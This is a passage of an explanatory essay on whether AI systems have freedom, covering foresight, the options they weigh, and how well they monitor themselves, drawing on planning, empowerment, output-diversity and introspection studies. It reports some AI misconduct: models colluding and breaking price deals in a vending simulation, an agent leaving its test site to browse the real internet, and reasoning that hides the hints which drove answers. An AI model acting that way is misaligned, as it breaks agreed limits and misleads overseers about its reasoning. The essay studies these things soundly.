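The kind of work matters even more. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to calculate the length of real workplace tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR's staff also asked models to design new evaluations. They judged none of them useful, though the newest models came close, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good evaluation involves anticipating how future models will behave and what researchers will want to know about them, so this failure may be better evidence about foresight than success on a week of programming is. It could equally reflect poor taste in research questions.

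### Plans inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it might never plan beyond the next token. Rhyming verse is a convenient test. A model that has to write the line after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" could choose a rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it, or start writing and look for a rhyme only at the end.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes their finding that patterns of internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line. The same paper proposes that a model plans if it represents a later token in advance and this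 representation influences the tokens in between. The second condition distinguishes planning from prediction, because a model could predict a later token without that prediction influencing the tokens before it.

Later studies looked for the same kind of planning in models whose internals anyone can inspect. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of it in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the internal patterns for the rhyme and checked whether the words leading up to it changed. They changed more than random variation would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in the smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

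*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished information that a model has from information that it uses. Ma and Rui trained a simple statistical tool to read the rhyme of a couplet's second line from a model's activity at the line break. The tool worked better in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, up to 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, but their output did change when the activity at the last word of the first line was replaced. These models apparently continued to rely on that word for the rhyme and made little use of the information stored at the line break.

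The other models may still plan despite that result. They may choose words that lead to the rhyme but retrieve the rhyme from somewhere else. But the result does show that finding information about the future inside a system isn't enough to establish foresight, since that information may not affect what the system does.

The plans in these experiments are also very short. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, or a couple of seconds of speech. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's tool was barely better at predicting the word eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies. So there is good evidence that some language models plan internally when a task demands it, but little evidence that they hold much longer plans, such as one for next week, in this way.

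Language-model agents can make longer plans by writing them down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50 per cent horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, on a different set of tasks from METR's. Again, this measures difficulty, but it suggests that a model depends heavily on writing for its longest work. People do too, and an architect who plans on paper still has foresight. To test whether a written plan guides an agent, researchers could change a late step and see whether the agent prepares for it differently.

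### A year of running a vending business

Simulated businesses come closer to testing foresight over months. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

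In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. We can't compare this directly with the $63,000, because competitors share customers and drive prices down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

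An agent can complete a year-long simulation without planning a year ahead. One that reorders drinks whenever fewer than thirty cans remain needs to think only as far as the next delivery, and it could follow that rule for decades. Decisions in which this week's profit conflicts with next month's reveal more about how far ahead an agent plans.

One such conflict arose when GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and then sold below it. Suppose each machine earns $10 a day at the agreed price. A machine that undercuts the others earns $18 on the first day, but then its rivals retaliate and it earns $5 a day after that. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, keeping the deal is worth $100 and breaking it is worth $63. With a factor of 0.5, keeping it is worth $20 and breaking it is worth $23. A seller would therefore cheat only if it gave little enough weight to future earnings.

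But we can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was short-sighted. It might have expected its rivals to respond slowly. Or it might have proposed the deal only to get them to raise their prices, which would take more foresight than honouring the deal. Andon Labs could find out more by varying how quickly the rivals retaliate. If the model undercut them just as readily when retaliation was certain and costly, it would probably be neglecting later losses.

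### Chess, routine work and living for the day

A chess program may plan further ahead on the board than any human, but it plans only chess moves. It can't anticipate that its opponent will get tired or that someone will unplug it. A single number for its planning horizon would mislead, because the horizon is zero outside chess. A person who sees only three moves ahead but knows she must leave at six to collect her son has more foresight in most of the ways that matter in her life.

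Even in chess, search depth is an unreliable guide to foresight. A program that stops searching at a fixed depth may give up one pawn after another to delay the loss of its queen, because the delay pushes the loss beyond the last position it examines. The computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect. A shallow search can still produce far-sighted play if the program's scoring rule penalises weaknesses that will matter only forty moves later. Some networks also seem to look ahead without a separate search program. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found learned look-ahead inside a network trained to play chess.

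An agent can also run for a very long time with almost no foresight. One that sorts a company's email for a year, responding only to the latest message, has a planning horizon close to zero. Running times have grown enormously, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. To stay coherent for that long, an agent must keep track of its goal, which is different from foreseeing where its actions lead.

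Reasoning before each step doesn't guarantee foresight either, because all of the reasoning may be about the current step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares agents that judge each action by how good it looks at the moment with agents that also evaluate what would follow. The agents that judged one step at a time often chose a first action with a high immediate score and a poor long-term result. Their performance fell quickly as the tasks got longer, even when they had full information about how their actions would change the situation. The performance of agents that looked ahead fell more slowly.

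With people, a different difficulty is that their habits are poor evidence of how far ahead they can plan. Suppose Nadia spends her wages by Thursday, never books a holiday and has no idea what she will be doing next year. Someone watching her ordinary weeks would infer a very low discount factor. But when her sister fell ill, she organised six months of care without much trouble. She seems no less free than her neighbour who has a pension spreadsheet, and she is certainly freer than someone whose brain injury prevents him from considering next month at all. Her freedom depends on how far ahead she can plan when she has reason to.

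Similarly, an AI agent might act on the latest message by default but plan well when instructed to. METR partly allows for this by adjusting an agent's tools and set-up on a small group of practice tasks before the real test. However, Nadia noticed for herself that her sister's illness called for a plan. An agent that plans only when a user tells it to has a more limited ability to plan, because someone else has to recognise when planning is needed.

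### When more foresight gives more control

Other things being equal, an agent that can foresee and use consequences a day further ahead has more control than one that can't. How much more depends on how far ahead it can already see. An extra day would greatly increase the control of a system that sees only a few seconds ahead, but would add almost nothing for a person planning her retirement. So a system that plans twice as far ahead as another isn't necessarily twice as free.

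Foresight can even make an agent easier for other people to control. A threat of dismissal next month works only on a worker who thinks about next month, and a promise of a later reward can keep her in a job she hates. She still has more control than a colleague who never thinks ahead, because she can look for another job before she is dismissed, if other jobs are available.

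## How many options a system has and considers

Foresight is of little use to an agent that can do only one thing. A passenger who learns that her train will be late benefits if she can take a bus or move her meeting, but not if she can only wait. A system with more options therefore seems to have more freedom, though "having options" can mean several things, and the most obvious way of counting them gives strange results.

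### Open, represented and weighed options

Suppose a fire alarm wakes a hotel guest on the fifth floor. She could leave by the corridor, wait in her room for the firefighters, jump from the window, or take an outside staircase whose door is behind a curtain. She has never looked there, so the staircase doesn't occur to her. She thinks of jumping but dismisses it at once, then considers whether the corridor is safer than waiting. Four options are open to her, meaning she could take them. She represents three, meaning she has them in mind in some form. She seriously weighs two, meaning she compares their merits before she acts. She might also weigh an option that isn't open, such as taking a lift that has lost power.

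The staircase gives her no extra control unless she notices it. The hotel's architect decided whether to build it, so only finding it depends on her. We should therefore compare two agents' self-control by putting them in the same situation and asking how many of the open options each would find and weigh. List's requirement that a free agent have alternatives concerns only which options are open, whether or not the agent notices them.

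A chess program represents almost all the options it has. In a typical middlegame position it has thirty or forty legal moves and lists every one, whereas grandmasters occasionally overlook a legal move.

The number of options a chatbot has depends on what we count as an option. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so in a sense it represents 100,000 options at each step. But giving a word a probability is different from considering what it refers to. If a user asks where to go on holiday and the model answers "Lisbon", the token "Porto" also had some probability, but the model did not necessarily assess Porto as a destination. It may have compared four cities in its reasoning, or none.

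### Economists on freedom of choice

Economists traditionally value a set of options by its best option. By this measure, if Ada prefers apples to pears, a shop that sells both is worth no more to her than one that sells only apples. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this measure leaves out something people care about. Someone who fasts eats as little as someone who is starving, but his situation is very different because he could have eaten.

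In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer and started from three plausible axioms. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

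Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts these axioms has to rank sets by the number of options in them. For example, a menu with only tea offers the same freedom as a menu with only juice. The two stay equal when coffee is added to both, so tea and coffee offer the same freedom as juice and coffee. A menu with only coffee also equals a menu with only milk, so after adding juice to both, juice and coffee equal juice and milk. Tea and coffee therefore equal juice and milk, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Larger menus always offer more freedom. Tea and coffee offer more than tea alone, so with juice added to both, three drinks offer more than two.

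Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a naive principle. It wrongly assumes that a new option adds the same amount of freedom to every set. For example, a commuter who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does one who can travel only in a blue car. If each also gets a red car, the axioms imply that they are still equally free, although the first can now choose between driving and taking the train while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

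Sen's main objection was that the value of the options matters. Three dreadful options, he thought, do not offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. A defender of counting could reply that someone with dreadful options is worse off but no less free. This reply is hard to maintain when a robber says "your money or your life" and then adds "or your left hand". The victim now has three options instead of two, but hardly anyone would call him freer.

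One way to allow for diversity is to group similar options and count the groups, so that two cars count once and a train counts separately. The boundaries between groups can be hard to draw, because each shade in a long series from red to blue resembles its neighbours, but the ends of the series are quite different. Another approach counts only options whose loss would reduce the person's freedom, but we then have to decide which options those are. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, combined the freedom a set offers with the person's preferences among the options. Like partial orders, the rankings they studied can leave some pairs of sets unranked. This seems right for a traveller comparing three slow routes with one fast one.

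These proposals rank the situations people are in and ignore what people notice. Durham (2020), in *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems*, requires more. The agent must read the options into memory and have time to give each one a weight, since otherwise it acts on instinct. Durham's measure of how free it is to choose a given option is

freedom = constant × (1 ÷ uncertainty of the outcome) × time taken × distance to the most similar alternative

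The last factor reflects the idea that choosing between a carrot and a pepper is freer than choosing between two nearly identical carrots. But it goes too far, because adding a second carrot to a fridge that contains a carrot and a pepper makes the choice of a carrot almost entirely unfree, even though the pepper is still there. The formula also implies that someone who takes twice as long over the same decision is twice as free, though Durham leaves open whether faster choices might be better.

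### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, count an agent's options by their effects. They noticed that players of the board game Othello do better, on average, when they have more moves available. But a plain count of actions can mislead, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore defined empowerment as the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will detect later. In symbols,

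empowerment = max [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)]

where *A* is the action or sequence of actions and *S* is the later state of the sensors. H(*S*) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

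If every action has one definite result, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the resulting state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, explain that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In their example, an agent in a maze of square cells can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open ground, these five actions lead to five different squares, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so the agent can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Over two steps, the agent has 25 sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 squares from open ground (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

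Empowerment also distinguishes control from mere variety. Suppose the floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to one of the five squares at random. The agent can still end up in five places, but its empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect where it goes.

What an agent knows can also matter. For example, suppose there are two rooms, each with two levers. The left lever opens the door in one room, and the right lever opens it in the other. An agent that knows which room it is in can decide whether the door opens, which gives it one bit. If it doesn't know, either lever has a 50 per cent chance of working, so its choice of lever carries no information about whether the door will open. Salge and colleagues describe versions of the measure that account for this ignorance.

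But empowerment does not measure whether an agent considers its options. A robot on open ground that always walks north has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as one that inspects all five squares it could reach. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, but only to calculate how much influence is available to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximum to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do in it.

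Some researchers instead measure effective empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) describes as how readily an agent's actual way of choosing informs its future state. This measure reflects the agent's behavior more closely than empowerment does, but it still doesn't show whether the agent weighs its options. Looking one step ahead, the robot that always walks north has an effective empowerment of zero, because its action never varies. A robot that compared all five squares and chose north every time would also get zero, while one that picks among the five actions at random gets the full 2.32 bits.

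In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated agents' effective empowerment by training neural networks to measure how much knowing an agent's action improves predictions of its later observations. The agents' goals varied between runs, so even an agent that always chose sensibly would act in various ways. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped these agents use the options they had.

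The measure also detected an agent gaining access to more options. On a shopping website where agents first had to find a username and password, entering valid details had an average score of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, but the estimates can be.)

On other tasks, high scores had little to do with useful control. One model scored well on a copy of the website Reddit partly because, in 40 per cent of its runs, it left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test, small models that invented various invalid commands and received various error messages scored higher than a larger model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that one strong job offer may be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, which is close to Sen's objection to counting. The agents they tested are now old, but these problems come from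 the measure and could affect newer agents too.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment for a different purpose, which is to train a coding assistant to increase the programmer's influence over the result. An assistant could do this well without having many options itself.

### How varied the answers of language models are

A language model can't weigh an idea that never comes up, so researchers have examined how varied models' ideas are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used numerical representations of the answers' meaning to score how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average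 similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the effect, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. They also found that 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this might reflect human habits.

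Two later studies compared models with people. The first, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 open models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. The human figure is more fairly compared with 0.750 than with 0.857, because nobody asked the same person the same question fifty times, and one person's answers might also be very repetitive.

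Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for single words, which avoided the need for measures of similarity. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95 per cent of the time, whereas 31 per cent of American students in an earlier study named it first. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. The methods differed somewhat, since the students were listing as many examples as they could. The students were more predictable than the models when naming a country, because 66 per cent of them named the United States, which the models almost never did.

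Training may be part of the explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers during training prefer familiar text. If several answers are equally good, training then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + *a*/*b* and rescales the results to sum to 1, where *a* is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text and *b* is how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If *a* is 0.6, close to what the researchers estimated from one set of ratings, and *b* is 0.15, the power is 5 and the probabilities become about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. The model still represents all three jokes, but users will nearly always get the same one.

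Parikh's results suggest that much of the narrowing happens earlier, when developers train a model on examples of good answers. In one open model, this step raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23 to 54 per cent, and later training raised it only to 57. Some of the increase may come from the model learning to answer questions at all.

Zhang and colleagues recover variety by asking a model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, which made answers in creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers works about as well or better. Asking for originality is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request to discourage clichés made the answers less similar but did not significantly increase the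 number of distinct ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were "durian", so the models clearly represented fruits other than apples but still gave much the same answers.

### Why random sampling is not weighing

Making a language model's choice of words more random is the easiest way to get more variety from it. But variety alone doesn't show that the model has compared options, just as a traveller who picks her destination by throwing a dart at a map may visit a different city every year without comparing any two of them. Durham similarly says that a random act is no freer than a fully determined one.

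Random variety also differs from having unusual preferences. When Parikh asked models to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight trials, while most models said cheddar. Other models gave rare answers mainly because they chose more randomly. When Parikh requested the least random setting, one of these models, WizardLM-2, gave some of the most conventional answers of all. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models looked diverse because their answers in certain languages were gibberish. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) similarly warns against judging diversity without also considering quality.

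An agent that weighs alternatives may still produce little variety. One that compares ten flights and always finds the cheapest will give the same answer every time. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh found that 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. We can't tell from the number of different outputs whether a model that answered "oak" when asked for a tree had considered several trees or had only reasoned that oak was the expected answer.

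Randomness can still help an agent find options. Suppose an agent drafts twenty plans partly at random, checks each for problems and carries out the best. Sampling supplies the options, and the agent chooses among them by comparison. This is generate-and-test, as in Dennett's tower. It works badly if the drafts are all alike. *PRISM* (2026) describes this as a drawback of narrow output, since repeated samples revisit the same solutions and miss rarer but better ones.

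### When more options do not mean more freedom

Extra options can make choosing harder, an effect called choice overload. In an experiment that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a stall with 6 jams bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at a stall with 24. A 2010 review by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found that the average effect across 50 such experiments was close to zero, so choice overload seems to depend heavily on the circumstances. AI agents may have a related problem. When Song and colleagues added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, which creates more possible arrangements, agents used a smaller share of the influence available to them. Extra options may still be useful, because an agent that can quickly set aside the irrelevant ones loses little.

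Trivial options are a more serious problem for any measure that counts options. A lamp that can show a million distinguishable shades to its own light sensor has an empowerment of about 20 bits, while a prisoner who can either stay in his cell or walk out of the gate has one bit. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that if a creature living in darkness can produce a flash that it sees, the ability adds to its empowerment whether or not it is useful. Such a measure can't by itself rank agents by the freedom people care about.

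Freedom also doesn't require an agent to consider every option open to it. Chess programs skip most lines of play without choosing worse moves. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that it would lose its queen after one reply to a second move. It can skip the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. With 30 moves available at each turn and a search four moves deep, this shortcut can reduce the number of final positions examined from 810,000 to about 1,800, and the chosen move still has exactly the same score. Similarly, a booking agent that seriously considered deleting the traveller's calendar before every purchase would be no freer than one that never considered it.

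The effect of excluding an option depends on whether the agent would reconsider it if there were a good reason to. A surgeon treating a sprained ankle saves herself pointless thought by not considering amputation, but she would consider it if the foot developed gangrene. A man with a severe phobia of flying may plan all his journeys without considering a plane, and he still wouldn't consider one if his daughter fell ill on another continent, so he has lost an option he needs. Testers could check this in a booking agent that has only ever booked trains by cancelling all the trains and seeing whether it looks for a flight.

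## How well a system monitors itself

An agent that has compared every sensible flight may still book the wrong day, and it can correct the mistake only if it notices. A system monitors itself when it tracks its own states, reasoning and conduct in a way that can change what it does. This involves at least four abilities, which Priya, an accountant, might use while finishing a tax return. She sees that she has entered an invoice twice (detecting an error). She realises that she isn't sure of the rule on foreign income and looks it up (knowing what she knows). She tells a colleague that she is too tired to start another return (reporting her own state). She suspects that she is allowing a doubtful deduction because she wants the client to like her, and decides not to act on that wish (evaluating her own motives). Someone can be good at some of these and bad at others. For example, many accountants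 check their work carefully but never question their motives.

### The wasp and the cricket

Dennett's best-known example of a creature that fails to monitor itself was the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and checks again. She will supposedly repeat this forty times without noticing. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. In *Elbow Room* he used the word "sphexish", which he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, to describe a common fear about free will, that people are just as mechanical as the wasp but less obviously so.

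The experiments had much more varied results than the story suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre also found a colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested another wasp on several days, and each time she gave up the extra check after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 places each. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time, ten broke the routine, five stopped looking for their prey and four didn't finish for other reasons.

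Even the wasps that repeat the routine may not be making a mistake. Brockmann thought that the routine helps because prey easily gets stuck in the burrow when a wasp pulls it in backwards. And a wasp that stops checking may not have noticed anything, since an urge to check could fade with use. The number of repetitions is therefore weak evidence about self-monitoring. An AI agent that runs the same failing command ten times might be stuck, or it might be waiting for a server to recover. Testers could find out which by telling it that the server has been shut down permanently.

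### Errors noticed and errors corrected

Some thermostats have a fault sensor. If the thermometer reads minus 40 degrees in a living room, the thermostat switches the heater off and turns on a warning light. It detects an error in its own working and changes what it does, so it monitors itself a little. But it can detect only the faults its designer listed, and it would miss a lamp warming the thermometer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a similar alarm for language models, which reports tampering whenever the network's activity exceeds a threshold. The paper points out that this alarm could be very accurate without monitoring the network's states as such. It would still be useful for control, like the thermostat's alarm.

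An agent may notice far more than the thermostat does but do less about what it notices. For example, it might write in its notes that it has counted March twice in a sales report, then send the report anyway. Leaving an error isn't always a failure, since a person can reasonably ignore a typo in a private memo. To find out whether noticing errors gives an agent any control over them, testers could plant serious errors in 100 of its drafts. An agent that flags 90 of the errors and fixes 10 is better at detecting errors than one that flags 30 and fixes 28, but it has less control over them. The testers should include some sound drafts too, because an agent that rewrote everything would remove the planted errors and add new ones.

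Needless corrections were a problem for earlier models. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, so it must have introduced more errors than it fixed. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often go back and change a step. An agent could hardly finish a week's worth of programming without correcting many of its own mistakes. Much of this correction depends on outside evidence, such as a failed test, but so does much of Priya's.

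### Knowing what one knows

A system is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough for useful self-knowledge. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70 per cent confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which answers to check. Another model states 90 per cent confidence for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 per cent for the other 40, of which 16 are right. It also gets 70 right and is just as well calibrated, but it can check the 40 answers it is less sure of.

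OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, but that the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points afterwards. Those figures use the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, which may differ from the confidence a model expresses in writing. It is harder for a model to predict, before answering a question, whether it will answer correctly. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which researchers trained models to do this with some success.

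A system's confidence estimates add to its self-control only if they affect what it does. A booking agent that is unsure whether "next Friday" means the 11th or the 18th should ask the user. If it assigns each date a probability of 50 per cent and books the 11th without asking, its calibration has had no effect on the booking.

### Can language models report their own states?

People know some things about themselves in a way that others can't, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can usually recognise without watching your own behaviour. An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model has privileged access. For instance, a model can estimate the temperature setting that controls how random its word choices are, but a different model can estimate it equally well by reading the same text.

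Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having models predict their own behaviour. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, without letting it write the reply first. They trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old.

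These abilities were narrow. The models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5 per cent correct, against 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o). Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by running through the start of its reply internally.

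Predicting your own behavior helps with self-control, but the prediction doesn't have to come from introspection. Ulysses knew he would need to be tied to the mast because Circe had warned him about the Sirens. An agent that reads its own log and sees that it has made the same mistake six times can change course without any special access to its internal states. Introspection matters most when the evidence isn't yet visible from outside.

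Lindsey (2026) looked for introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose experiments Anthropic first published in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced inside a Claude model. While the model answered a question, he added that pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

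Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. One large Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers at the best layer of the network, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the detections may come from a tendency to say yes, since under one strong injection the Qwen model also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

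Training affects whether models report what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that an open Google model detected 10.8 per cent of injections. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, it detected 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs of injections in the internal probabilities of models whose written answers denied them. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it did not register an injection.

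Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect changes to their own activity. They added trials in which they left the network alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported one in these trials too. The two models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer. They may have detected only that something was odd. That would still be useful for self-control, just as a driver who hears a strange noise can pull over without knowing whether it comes from the engine or the road.

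Success on such tests may also require less self-knowledge than it appears. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 11.1 per cent. But a simple statistical tool found the sentence from the model's activity with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and the tool did better than chance even on an untrained network. The alteration left a trace that was easy to find, so the model's success doesn't show that it could report on the rest of its processing.

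By contrast, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no such ability in eight smaller open models. Over 78,000 measurements, the models' answers about whether anything had changed were no better than chance. Yet in the two models Ferrara checked most closely, a statistical tool could detect the changes from the models' activity with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. One model always gave the same answer but was less confident in it after a real change. Size may explain part of the difference from Lindsey's results. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports introspection in models with as few as two or three billion parameters, so the kind of change and the way of asking must matter too.

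One of Lindsey's smaller results may be the most informative for measuring freedom. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. It mostly needed someone to tell it what to look for, like an agent that plans only when told to.

### Explanations that come too late

To test whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 tests of 12 open models, whose explanations were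 faithful between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. The kind of hint also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

A model's written reasoning can guide its answer, or it can be an explanation made up after the answer is settled. Researchers can tell which by corrupting one step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions a study in which steps stopped influencing the answer 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning. If an agent "decides" to be careful after that point, the decision comes too late to affect the answer, though it could affect the agent's next action.

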